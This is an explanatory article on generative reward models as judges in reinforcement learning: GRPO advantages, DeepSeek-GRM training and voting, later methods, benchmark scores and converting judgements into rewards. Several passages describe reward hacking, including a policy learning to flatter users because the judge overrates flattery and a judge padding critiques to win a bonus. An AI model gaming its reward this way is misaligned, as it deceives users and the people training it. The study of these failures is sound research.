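# Generative reward models as reward signals in online reinforcement learning and as offline evaluators of foundation models

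## What a generative reward model is, and the three uses proposed for it

A generative reward model (GRM) is a language model that judges answers by writing text, usually an assessment followed by a score or a choice between answers. A program then extracts the score or choice. The older kind of reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns only a number. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a language model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored higher.

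In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. They ended by proposing three uses to explore: supplying the reward while another model trains, increasing the computation used by the reward model and the trained model together, and comparing finished models.

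### The online training loop

The policy is the model being trained. Online training uses answers generated by the current policy, so the answers being judged change as the policy changes. Much of the work on generative judges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers, known as rollouts.
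3. A reward model, or some other check, gives each rollout a reward.
4. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the other rewards in the same group.
5. The trainer adjusts the policy's weights. Tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) become more probable if they came from a rollout with a positive advantage, and less probable if the advantage was negative.

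The next step starts from the adjusted policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts per question, while *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 8. Two mechanisms keep a single step from changing the policy too much. Clipping limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the training objective, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. Some trainers omit the penalty.

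For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token of the rollout receives that same value. The group mean is a baseline: it tells the trainer what the policy normally achieves on this prompt. The earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the baseline with a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves that memory and computation.

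If four rollouts score 6, 7, 7 and 8, their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is about 0.71. Dividing the deviations from the mean (-1, 0, 0 and 1) by the standard deviation gives advantages of about -1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then makes the first answer less likely and the last more likely, while the two middle answers contribute nothing to the update.

If all four rollouts score 7, every deviation is zero, and so is the standard deviation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) includes a small constant in the formula's denominator, which avoids division by zero and leaves every advantage at zero. The policy learns nothing from such a group, despite the compute spent generating four answers and four judgements.

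The formula has two further consequences for what a judge has to be good at. First, it discards the level and spread of the scores, so 1, 5, 5 and 9 give exactly the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8. A harsh judge and a lenient one therefore train the policy identically if they space the answers in the same proportions. Raychev and colleagues ran into this when they trained their own judges with GRPO. They had added a bonus for verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, but the bonus multiplied every correct reward in a group by the same factor, so the normalisation cancelled almost all of it. Second, the formula magnifies small errors when the scores in a group are close. If four answers are equally good and the judge happens to give one of them 8 and the rest 7, that answer receives an advantage of 1.73, more than the best answer earned in the first example.

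### Tasks with no exact check

For some tasks, the reward in the third step needs no model. A short program can compare a final number with the known answer to a math problem, or run code against its tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. According to *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), this work has concentrated on mathematical word problems, code generation and logic puzzles, because they have well-structured reference answers that a rule can compare with the model's output. Relying on such answers and rules limits the amount and variety of training material the method can use.

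Most requests to an assistant have no such answer. One test question in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a request for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. No program can check whether a post is engaging, and older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text do not help, since two good posts may share few words. The criteria also differ between requests, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out. A legal summary, for example, has to meet different standards than a bedtime story. Training on such tasks needs a judge that has learned what people prefer.

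### Kinds of reward model and of judging

Liu, Wang and colleagues sort reward models by what they produce. A scalar model produces only a number. A semi-scalar model produces a written critique and a separate number. A generative model produces only text, from which the number must be extracted.

The scalar kind, also known as discriminative, is a language model with its last stage replaced. *RRC* (2026) describes the design: the question and the answer pass through the network together, and a linear projection maps the final hidden representation to a single score. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out the usual training, which follows the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, and training fits the scores r so that

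$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer the first answer.

Verdicts also differ in how many answers they cover. Pointwise judging scores each answer separately, while pairwise judging picks the better of two. An example from Mahan and colleagues can illustrate all of these types of judging. The request is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The scores and wordings in the table are illustrative.

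| Kind of judge | Output | What the trainer uses |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, pointwise | A: 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Semi-scalar, pointwise | A: "Two ocean animals, as requested; no detail." With it, a separate 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Generative, pointwise | A: "Two ocean animals, as requested; no detail. Score: 8" | 8, extracted from the text |
| Scalar, pairwise | A against B: +0.6 | The sign: A wins |
| Generative, pairwise | "The request was for two. A names two and B names three. Better: A" | A wins |

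The trained judge of Mahan and colleagues did choose A, on the ground that the question asked for two species.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than this scheme does. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) ask a language model whether a solution is correct and take the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. They call this verifier generative, although Liu, Wang and colleagues class it as semi-scalar. Raychev and colleagues also count a judge that writes only the letter A or B as generative. Claims about the benefits of generative reward models usually concern reasoning judges, which write out a chain of reasoning before their verdict.

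An example from Zhang and colleagues shows what written reasoning can add. A man cancels a $60 cable package and takes three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two normally cost $10 each, with 20 per cent off for taking them together. A model's solution applied the discount as if $10 were the price of the pair, not of each service, so it counted $8 for the two and gave a saving of $42. The right answer is $34. A discriminative model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The verifier that reasoned first marked the third step as incorrect and answered No, and its score averaged 0.0015 over repeated samples. This single example was chosen to illustrate the method and doesn't show how often the difference arises.

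The other attraction of a generative judge is that its assessment can vary between runs, so a trainer can sample several judgements of the same answers and average the scores, add them up or take the majority verdict. The literature calls this voting@k, where k is the number of judgements. Repeated sampling doesn't help with a scalar model, because it returns the same number each time it sees the same answer.

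Zheng and colleagues note that pointwise scores may miss fine differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes, while the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. In a GRPO group of 8 rollouts, scoring each answer takes 8 judgements and comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to guard against a preference for whichever answer comes first. Liu, Yu and colleagues worked mainly with pointwise judges because they need fewer judgements. Pairwise judges are better suited to the online version of Direct Preference Optimization, which Raychev and colleagues used, than to GRPO. In this method, the policy samples two answers per prompt and learns directly from which one the judge prefers.

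### From AI feedback to generative reward models

Language models have been used to supply preferences since at least December 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI*, gave a model pairs of answers to harmful requests and asked which was better under one of about ten written principles. They trained a conventional preference model on its choices and on human labels for helpfulness, and that model, rather than the judge, supplied the reward in the training loop. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes this method from asking the language model for the reward directly. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues studied language models as judges for evaluating finished chatbots rather than training them, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Those judges were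 general-purpose models working from a prompt. Zhang and colleagues in August 2024 and Mahan and colleagues that October trained language models specifically to judge. Mahan and colleagues found that, on data like that used for training, generative judges without this specific training did worse than Bradley-Terry models, while the trained judge matched them. The trained judge also did better than the Bradley-Terry models on unfamiliar data.

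### The three proposals and their stated limits

DeepSeek-GRM followed in April 2025. It is a pointwise judge that writes principles (criteria for the case at hand), then a critique based on them, and then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning and tested it on collections of answers with known preferences. They mention the three further uses in only one sentence of their conclusion.

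The first proposed use is in online reinforcement learning, where generative reward models would serve as "versatile interfaces of reward systems". One judge would handle many kinds of task and accept one, two or several answers in the same format. The second is "inference-time co-scaling with policy models", which means using more computation at run time, both for the policy to produce answers and for the judge to assess them. The third is as "robust offline evaluators for foundation models", which would compare finished general-purpose models by judging their stored answers. According to an appendix, the written principles might also show where a particular model is weak.

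The same appendix names two limits that bear on these plans. One is that generative reward models are inherently far less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which "inhibits its large-scale usage in online RL pipelines". A scalar model needs one pass through the network for each answer, while a generative judge needs a further pass for each token it writes. Liu, Wang and colleagues reply that the judge can draw its samples in parallel, so that eight take little longer than one. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, since all eight judgements still have to be written. They also suggest generating the principles for each prompt in advance and storing them, which would leave the judge less to write during training.

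The other limit is weaker performance on verifiable tasks. On a benchmark of answers whose correctness can be established, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 per cent, against 66.7 for a scalar model built on the same base. A tentative explanation is that scalar models may pick up hidden features of sound reasoning, whereas a generative judge has to work through the answer and may lack the skill to do so. When DeepSeek-GRM was given a reference answer, its score rose to 91.6 per cent. But a simple rule can often check a response against a reference answer, so this remedy helps most in cases where a learned judge is least needed.

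### Accuracy, training value and cost

Evidence that a judge is accurate, that it trains a better policy, or that it is affordable is weak evidence for the other two. Accuracy is agreement with people, or with labels that researchers trust, on a fixed set of answers. It matters most for offline evaluation, where the judge's verdicts are the final result. The type of error matters as well as the error rate, because random mistakes tend to even out over thousands of answers, while a consistent bias toward long answers favours whichever model writes at length.

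A judge's value for training has to be measured by training a policy with it. The policy keeps changing during training, so the judge soon has to score answers unlike those it was tested on, and the policy drifts towards whatever the judge overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to track. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size they tested, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons the judges that gave only a verdict produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that accuracy was a poor predictor of training value, but in their experiment the reasoning judges did better in training. Both experiments used another language model in place of true preferences, and in each the reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained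 differently, so neither result settles whether the reasoning itself helps.

Whether a judge that passes on both counts will be used depends on how much computing it needs. Liu, Yu and colleagues used four machines with eight processors each to train the policy and another four to run the reasoning judge, which doubled the hardware for a run of about 120 hours. An offline comparison avoids much of this computing because the answers are already written and the judge evaluates them only once.

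## Benchmark tests of judges that reason before scoring

Most of the evidence that generative reward models judge well comes from fixed test sets. Each item has a prompt and two or more stored answers, and people or an exact check have already determined which answer is best. A judge's score is the percentage of items on which it prefers that answer. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, the 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's judge, is a useful example because Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained scalar and pairwise judges from the same base model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, using as much of the same data as each design allowed.

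### How DeepSeek-GRM learns to judge

Before training the judge, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether written principles help. GPT-4o wrote principles and scores four times for each test item, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the right verdict. On Chat Hard, the adversarial prompts in the benchmark RewardBench, Gemma scored 59.1 per cent without principles, 64.0 with principles it wrote itself and 68.0 with GPT-4o's filtered principles. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. Filtering required the correct answers to the test items, which a judge in real use doesn't have, so these gains show only what good principles could add.

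The researchers therefore trained the judge to write better principles. Their method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, works as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger general-purpose model, judges each training item three times.
2. The researchers discard every judgement that ranks the wrong answer first. They also drop items on which all three judgements were right, because these are too easy to teach the new judge much.
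3. Some items are so hard that three attempts rarely produce a correct judgement. The researchers therefore sample another judgement with a hint, meaning that the prompt reveals which answer is best, and keep it if its scores agree.
4. Gemma learns to imitate the 186,000 surviving judgements, mixed with about 1.07 million examples of ordinary instruction following.
5. GRPO then trains the judge on 237,000 items. The judge takes the policy's place in the training loop: it writes four judgements of each item, and a simple rule rewards each one.

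If the judge gives the answers scores S₁ to Sₙ, and answer b is known to be the best, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_b > S_i \text{ for every other answer } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tie for first place counts as a failure. If three of the four judgements are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets -1.73, so the wrong judgement carries as much weight as the three correct ones together.

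A model given a hint about which answer is best sometimes skips examining the answers, especially on reasoning tasks, and a judge trained to imitate its judgements learns to do the same. Partly for this reason, the researchers added a reinforcement learning stage in which the judge sees no hints. That stage needed a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on particular kinds of item, such as the ordinary chat prompts in RewardBench.

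The rule in step five does not assess the principles or the critique, so a judgement that reaches the correct ranking by luck, with poor reasons, gets the same +1 as a well-argued one. Several later methods try to correct this.

### Voting and the meta reward model

To combine k judgements of the same answers, Liu, Wang and colleagues add up the scores that each answer received:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

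A single judgement scores each answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, so two good answers may well tie. Adding the scores from eight judgements gives a total from 8 to 80, which can reflect smaller differences. Each judgement also starts from its own principles, so the total combines several views of what the prompt requires. The researchers shuffle the answers before each judgement so that no answer benefits from always coming first.

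One example asks for a JavaScript function that lists the terms of a number sequence. The two programs are almost identical, but the first adds an extra term in one line and gives wrong results. On its first attempt, the judge found a mistake in both programs and scored them 8 each. On its second and third attempts, it found the mistake only in the first program and scored the two programs 5 and 9, then 7 and 10. The totals are 20 and 27, so the correct program wins.

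Simple addition gives a bad judgement the same weight as a good one. The researchers therefore trained a meta reward model, a scalar model also built on Gemma-2-27B, to predict from the text of a judgement whether its ranking is right. The system keeps the higher-rated half of the judgements and adds up only their scores. In the JavaScript example, the meta reward model scored the mistaken first judgement at -15.8 and the other two at 1.3 and 1.7.

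The table shows results on four test sets. PPE Preference contains people's choices between answers, while PPE Correctness contains answers to mathematics, coding and other questions whose correctness a program or answer key can check. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. "Most probable text" means that the judge always chose its most likely next token, whereas in the voting rows it sampled tokens at random.

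| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one random sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, most probable text | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
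| Scalar model on the same base | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

Voting with 8 samples raised the overall score by 2.7 points, and using 32 samples added only another 0.4. The gain was smaller compared with a single judgement from greedy decoding, which 32 votes beat by 1.1 points. With the meta reward model, 8 votes reached 72.0, more than 32 votes reached without it. Voting helped the other designs less. Eight votes raised a pairwise judge trained in the same way from 67.0 to 67.6, and a semi-scalar model from 68.5 to 68.8, because the semi-scalar model's score hardly changed even when its critique did.

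Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 with 32 votes, and a 671-billion-parameter judge scored 88.4 with one judgement. However, the larger judge was trained without reinforcement learning, on only 50,000 filtered judgements, so the comparison probably understates what a larger judge could do.

### What the scores depend on

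When the researchers removed the principles, the overall score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. Voting didn't make up for the loss, since with eight votes the judge scored 70.6 with principles and 68.0 without them. The trained judge's principles also helped GPT-4o, whose score on Chat Hard rose from 76.1 to 78.1 when it received them, slightly more than it had gained from the filtered principles in the first experiment. This is better evidence than the ablation alone that the content of the principles matters, because a judge that writes no principles also has less text in which to reason.

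Other parts of the training had effects of a similar size or larger. Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned judge's score from 68.8 to 69.9, and raised the score of a version not trained on the filtered judgements by more, from 66.1 to 68.7. Leaving out the ordinary instruction data caused the largest loss, lowering the fine-tuned judge's score from 68.8 to 63.3. Removing the mathematical preference data lowered the score on Chat Hard from 78.3 to 70.4, although Chat Hard tests conversation. Judging well seems to depend heavily on general ability and only partly on training in how to judge. The researchers give no error margins, so differences of about a point deserve little weight.

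The overall scores overstate how well DeepSeek-GRM compares with the scalar model. The scalar model leads on both PPE sets, including the one made of human choices. More than half of its lead on PPE Correctness comes from code. DeepSeek-GRM identified the correct program in a pair 50.1 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while the scalar model did so 68.8 per cent of the time. With 32 votes, DeepSeek-GRM scored 49.9 per cent, because voting does not help when the individual judgments are no better than chance. DeepSeek-GRM's advantage is mainly in safety. On RMB's harmlessness pairs it scored 76.1 and the scalar model 51.0, but on the helpfulness pairs the scalar model led by 83.0 to 80.5.

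Even DeepSeek-GRM's overall lead over the scalar model is uncertain, because the published RewardBench scores are inconsistent. Liu, Wang and colleagues report totals of 81.7 for the scalar model and 87.1 for a pairwise scalar model, but their subset scores average 87.1 for the scalar model and 81.7 for the pairwise one. If the error is in the totals, the scalar model's average over the four benchmarks would be 70.0, level with DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9 before voting.

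The meta reward model recovers some of the accuracy lost on verifiable tasks. Using only the judgement it rated highest out of 32 raised the PPE Correctness score to 65.2 but lowered the RMB score from 69.7 to 65.2. Keeping half the judgements was a compromise between the two scores. The best result for a generative judge therefore depends partly on a scalar model that rates the judgements.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model not trained as a judge, writes far longer chains of thought than the trained judges but did not score higher on RewardBench. It scored 84.9, compared with 86.0 for DeepSeek-GRM-27B and 85.3 for a 236-billion-parameter judge that had gone through only the fine-tuning stage. R1 was so slow and expensive to run that the researchers tested it on only 300 items, so chance alone could explain a gap of one or two points. The differences on individual subsets are larger. R1 had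 the highest score of any model on reasoning items, with 95.6 against 83.8 for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, but scored only 73.3 on safety against 88.0. Long reasoning seems to help a judge work through problems but to be of little use in recognizing what people consider an acceptable answer.

### What later methods reward

Later work has mostly kept the verdict reward and added something to improve the reasoning that precedes it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, did this by choosing which examples of reasoning the judge learns from. They first trained QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, with a reward for correct verdicts alone. This model then wrote several judgements of each training item. Among those with the right verdict, the researchers kept the one with the highest value of

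$$R^{*} = \bar{p}_{\text{reasoning}} \times \bar{p}_{\text{verdict}}$$

where each factor is the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens in that part of its text. A high value means that the model wrote the reasoning with confidence and was then confident of its verdict. It doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since a model can be confidently wrong about why an answer is better. The judge then learned from the selected examples and went through a last round of reinforcement learning on items that it still sometimes got wrong.

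Training on reasoning chosen by R\* worked only slightly better than training on randomly chosen reasoning with correct verdicts. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.3 to 81.9 with random choice and to 82.1 with R\*. For two Qwen models, the advantage over random choice was 0.8 points. Most of the benefit came from learning to reason towards correct verdicts. QwQ, the base model for the full 32-billion-parameter judge, already scored 90.4 before this training and reached 92.3 after it.

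A more direct test compares the judge's reasons with those that people give. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer suits mathematics better than judging, because a model rarely reaches the correct number by luck, while a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. The paper tests this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. Among the cases examined, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a right verdict with a flawed critique 26 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34 per cent, and a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained on verdicts alone, 44 per cent. In one example, the judge correctly prefers one account of the causes of the French Revolution because it is better structured, and says that both accounts are factually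 correct. The human critic preferred it because the other account contained historical errors.

"Flawed" here means that the critique has too little in common with the human one. The measure would therefore count a judge's good reason as a flaw if the human critic didn't mention it. The researchers checked their measure against their own labels for 49 critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main points from both critiques and compared them, it agreed with 92 per cent of the labels. When it assessed the judge's critique directly, without the human one, it agreed with 73 per cent. The human text seems to supply information that a strong model doesn't find on its own, though the sample is small.

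In training, a wrong verdict receives a reward of 0 and a right one receives 1, plus a bonus if the judge's critique shares enough main points with the human critique. The overlap measure counts both how many of the human's points the judge found and how many of the judge's points the human shared. Rewarding only how many of the human's points the judge found led to reward hacking, presumably because a judge can find more of them by making more criticisms.

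Few preference datasets contain written critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the bonus where there was no human text. Like DeepSeek, they call this a meta reward model, but theirs helps train the judge, while DeepSeek's filters votes after training. Adding the bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven benchmarks and also improved its explanations. The average of the seven scores rose modestly, from 61.6 to 63.4. The paper reports an overall score of 64.8, which doesn't match the seven scores listed beside it.

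*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge with only 4 billion parameters that writes its criteria from the prompt alone and then applies the same list to every answer. DeepSeek-GRM, by contrast, writes its principles after seeing the answers. A judge that does this while scoring each answer separately may hold two answers to the same prompt to different standards. Hu, He and colleagues first tested the shared list on Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model, without any training. On RewardBench 2, which offers four answers to each prompt, Qwen3-Max scored 76.7 with no explicit criteria, 78.8 with separate criteria for each answer, and 79.8 with one shared list.

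Training rewards the judge's criteria separately from its evaluations. For each prompt, the judge writes four lists of criteria and uses each list to evaluate the better and the worse answer twice. The reward for a list is the share of comparisons in which the better answer scores higher. Suppose the better answer scores 8 and 7 under one list, and the worse answer scores 7 and 6. The better answer wins three of the four comparisons and ties the other, so the list gets a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave the better answer 8 beats both evaluations of the worse answer and gets a reward of 1, while the one that gave it 7 beats only one of them and gets 0.5. Criteria get a high reward if they reliably separate good answers from bad ones, even though nobody has labelled the criteria themselves.

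With about 5,700 training pairs, the resulting judge scored 69.7 on PPE Correctness, ahead of both DeepSeek-GRM-27B and its scalar counterpart. Generative judges are therefore not inherently weak on verifiable tasks. The newer judge also started from a later base model, Qwen3-4B, so the improvement can't all be credited to the training method. Averaging four evaluations raised the score to 75.0. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this benefit to fewer ties, which supports the idea that voting helps partly by providing a finer scale.

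Written criteria don't always help, however. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests Rubric-RM-4B, a small judge that can write its own rubrics, or lists of criteria to apply. It scored 56.5 on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 51.3 with one of its own, and on the original RewardBench its score fell from 78.7 to 71.7. A poor rubric can lead the judge to assess the wrong things, which is a good reason to reward the criteria separately, as *CE-RM* does. *Judging the Justification* (2026) reports consistent gains over training on verdicts alone when the reward also covers the judge's justification.

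### Scores on the newer benchmarks

RewardBench contains about 3,000 pairs of answers covering chat, safety and reasoning. The best judges now score above 90 on it, so it no longer separates them well, though *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses it alongside a harder test. Three newer benchmarks make different demands:

- RewardBench 2 covers factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and the handling of ties. With four answers to choose from, a guess is usually right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on RewardBench.
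- RM-Bench tests whether style misleads the judge. As *FastGuide* (2026) describes it, the worse answer contains a small but decisive error, and both answers appear in a concise version, a detailed plain version and a detailed version with formatting.
- JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a plausible but incorrect one from the same model, on questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

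The scores below come from Chen et al., Wang et al. and Hu et al. RRM is the Reward Reasoning Model, which, like RM-R1, learned from verdicts alone. J1 is another judge from 2025 trained with reinforcement learning. A dash marks a score missing from all three papers.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 80.7 | 70.9 | – |
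| RRM-32B | Generative | 91.2 | 73.4 | 82.8 | 75.1 |
| J1-Llama-70B, pairwise | Generative | 93.3 | – | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| ReasonGRM-QwQ-32B | Generative | 92.3 | – | 86.3 | – |
| Judge trained on human critiques, 32B | Generative | – | 78.7 | – | – |
| CE-RM-4B, one evaluation | Generative | 89.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5, prompted as a judge | Generative | – | 83.4 | – | – |

Reasoning judges have their clearest advantage on RM-Bench. INF-ORM, the scalar model with the highest RewardBench score in the table, scores 24 points lower on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, while ReasonGRM scores 6 points lower. One possible explanation is that two of RM-Bench's four domains are mathematics and code, where a judge that works through an answer has a better chance of finding a small error. Another is that scalar models have learned to associate length and formatting with quality. Both may be true,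 and the overall score doesn't show how much each contributes.

On RewardBench 2, by contrast, INF-ORM beat every judge in the table except GPT-5. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 80.0, slightly above the 32-billion-parameter judge trained on human critiques. Wang and colleagues found that scalar models did better than generative judges at around 7 or 8 billion parameters but improved little with size. Their generative judge's score on this benchmark rose from 57.6 at 7 billion parameters to 78.7 at 32 billion. The models they compared had different base models and training data, so these results are only a rough indication of how each kind benefits from size.

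These scores are a lower bound on what judges could do by late 2026. Wang and colleagues published theirs in January, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer general-purpose models may well do better. JudgeBench and RM-Bench are still used as tests, including in *Judging the Justification*, which appeared in October.

Small score differences between papers are weak evidence that one judge is better than another. Wang and colleagues report 71.7 for Qwen3-Max on RewardBench 2, but Hu and colleagues obtained between 76.7 and 79.8 with three ways of prompting it to score answers one at a time. The difference of up to about eight points is larger than many of the gaps between judges in the table. On JudgeBench, *Judging the Justification* counts a verdict as correct only if it stays correct when the two answers are swapped, which is stricter than scoring each verdict once.

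All of these benchmarks also score only the verdict, so a judge that gives a flawed critique but the right verdict gets full credit. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends separate tests for finding errors in reasoning, because a model that can tell right final answers from wrong ones may be unable to locate the faulty step.

### Fixed answers and a changing policy

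The stored answers in a benchmark don't change in response to the judge. Suppose a judge's only error is that it always overrates answers that flatter the user, and that this makes it wrong on 2 per cent of the test items. It still scores 98 per cent. If the same judge supplies the reward in training, a policy that occasionally flatters the user will receive a higher reward whenever it does so. Each update then makes flattery more likely, until most of the policy's answers flatter the user and the judge overrates them.

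Benchmarks and training also differ in the answers being judged. A GRPO group contains several attempts by one policy at the same prompt, and these may be much closer in quality than answers from different models. JudgeBench comes closest to this because both answers in a pair come from the same model, but one of them is objectively correct, and many training prompts have no objectively correct answer.

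Wang and colleagues observed a related problem while training their judge. Their meta reward model rated critiques accurately at first, but when they left it unchanged, its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques became less like the examples the meta reward model had learned from. A test at the start of training would not have revealed this problem. Regular updates with new critiques kept the model accurate.

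Hu and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate more closely with success in later training than scores on the original RewardBench do. But even a good correlation across many judges can have exceptions. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies with successive versions of a single judge, the most accurate version was not the best reward.

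## Turning a written judgement into a usable reward

A judge can rank answers well and still train a policy badly, because GRPO also depends on the gaps between the rewards. *RRC*, an August 2026 study of what it calls ranking-based reward construction, compares a scalar model and a generative judge, both trained from Llama-3.2-3B on the same preferences. The generative judge was clearly better at choosing between answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but the policy trained with it was barely better, winning 31.4 per cent of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2, against 30.5 per cent for the policy trained with the scalar model.

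The study names two properties that a reward should have. Order preservation means that whenever one answer is better than another, it gets the higher reward. Margin awareness means that the gap between two rewards is proportional to the gap in quality:

$$r_i - r_j \propto q_i - q_j$$

where q is the true quality of an answer. If this holds, then r = bq + d for some positive b and some d. Since GRPO discards the level and spread of the rewards, the policy then gets exactly the advantages that true quality would have produced. A reward that preserves only the order gives no such guarantee.

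### Scores and token probabilities

The simplest method is to use the score that the judge writes, but two answers can then tie. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured a tie rate of 8.2 per cent across its benchmarks. Averaging two judgements per answer reduced the rate to 2.3 per cent, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47 per cent. A finer scale also helps, up to a point. Hu and colleagues let their judge score from 0 to 10 in half points, because scores in steps of 0.1 often drifted from the evidence in the written evaluation. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best range varied with the judge and the dataset.

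A trainer can also look at the probabilities behind the written score. Before a judge writes "7", the network assigns a probability p(s) to every possible score s, and the expected score is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s \, p(s)$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of an 8, and gives another a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. Using the most likely score discards this difference, and *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies such loss of information as a main reason why judges' scores and comparisons contradict each other. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the expected score was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases. Liu, Yu and colleagues used expected scores in their controlled training experiment.

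Expected scores help only if the judge's probability is still spread over several scores when it reaches the score. A judge that has just explained why an answer deserves a 7 will put almost all the probability on 7. This may be why, in the same 2025 study, judges using the expected score were more accurate without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Those judges were general-purpose models with no special training. Reasoning did help a judge trained to score. The 8-billion-parameter judge of Song and colleagues averaged 74.0 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench when it wrote critiques, and 71.6 when it wrote only scores.

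A pairwise judge writes a letter instead of a score, and the usual reward is the probability of that letter. The trainer takes the answer that the current policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token, and uses it as a reference. The judge compares each rollout o with this reference answer, and the reward is

$$r(o) = P(\text{``A''} \mid \text{prompt}, o, o_{\text{ref}})$$

where "A" is the label of the rollout. Here too, reasoning tends to settle the verdict before the judge writes the letter. To measure the effect, the researchers behind *RRC* trained a pointwise judge to reason and then write a quality label, and recorded the probability of the label. It fell between 0 and 0.1 in 42.3 per cent of cases and between 0.9 and 1 in 46.0 per cent, which left only 11.7 per cent in between. The judges in their training runs were pairwise, so these figures show the problem in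 a related model and don't measure it in the runs themselves.

Saturated probabilities work much like a pass or fail mark. Rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 give advantages of 1.01, 0.99, -0.99 and -1.01, which barely separate the best answer from the second best. If all four rollouts beat the reference, the rewards might be 0.999, 0.998, 0.998 and 0.997. Normalisation stretches these tiny differences into advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41, the same as for scores of 8, 7, 7 and 6.

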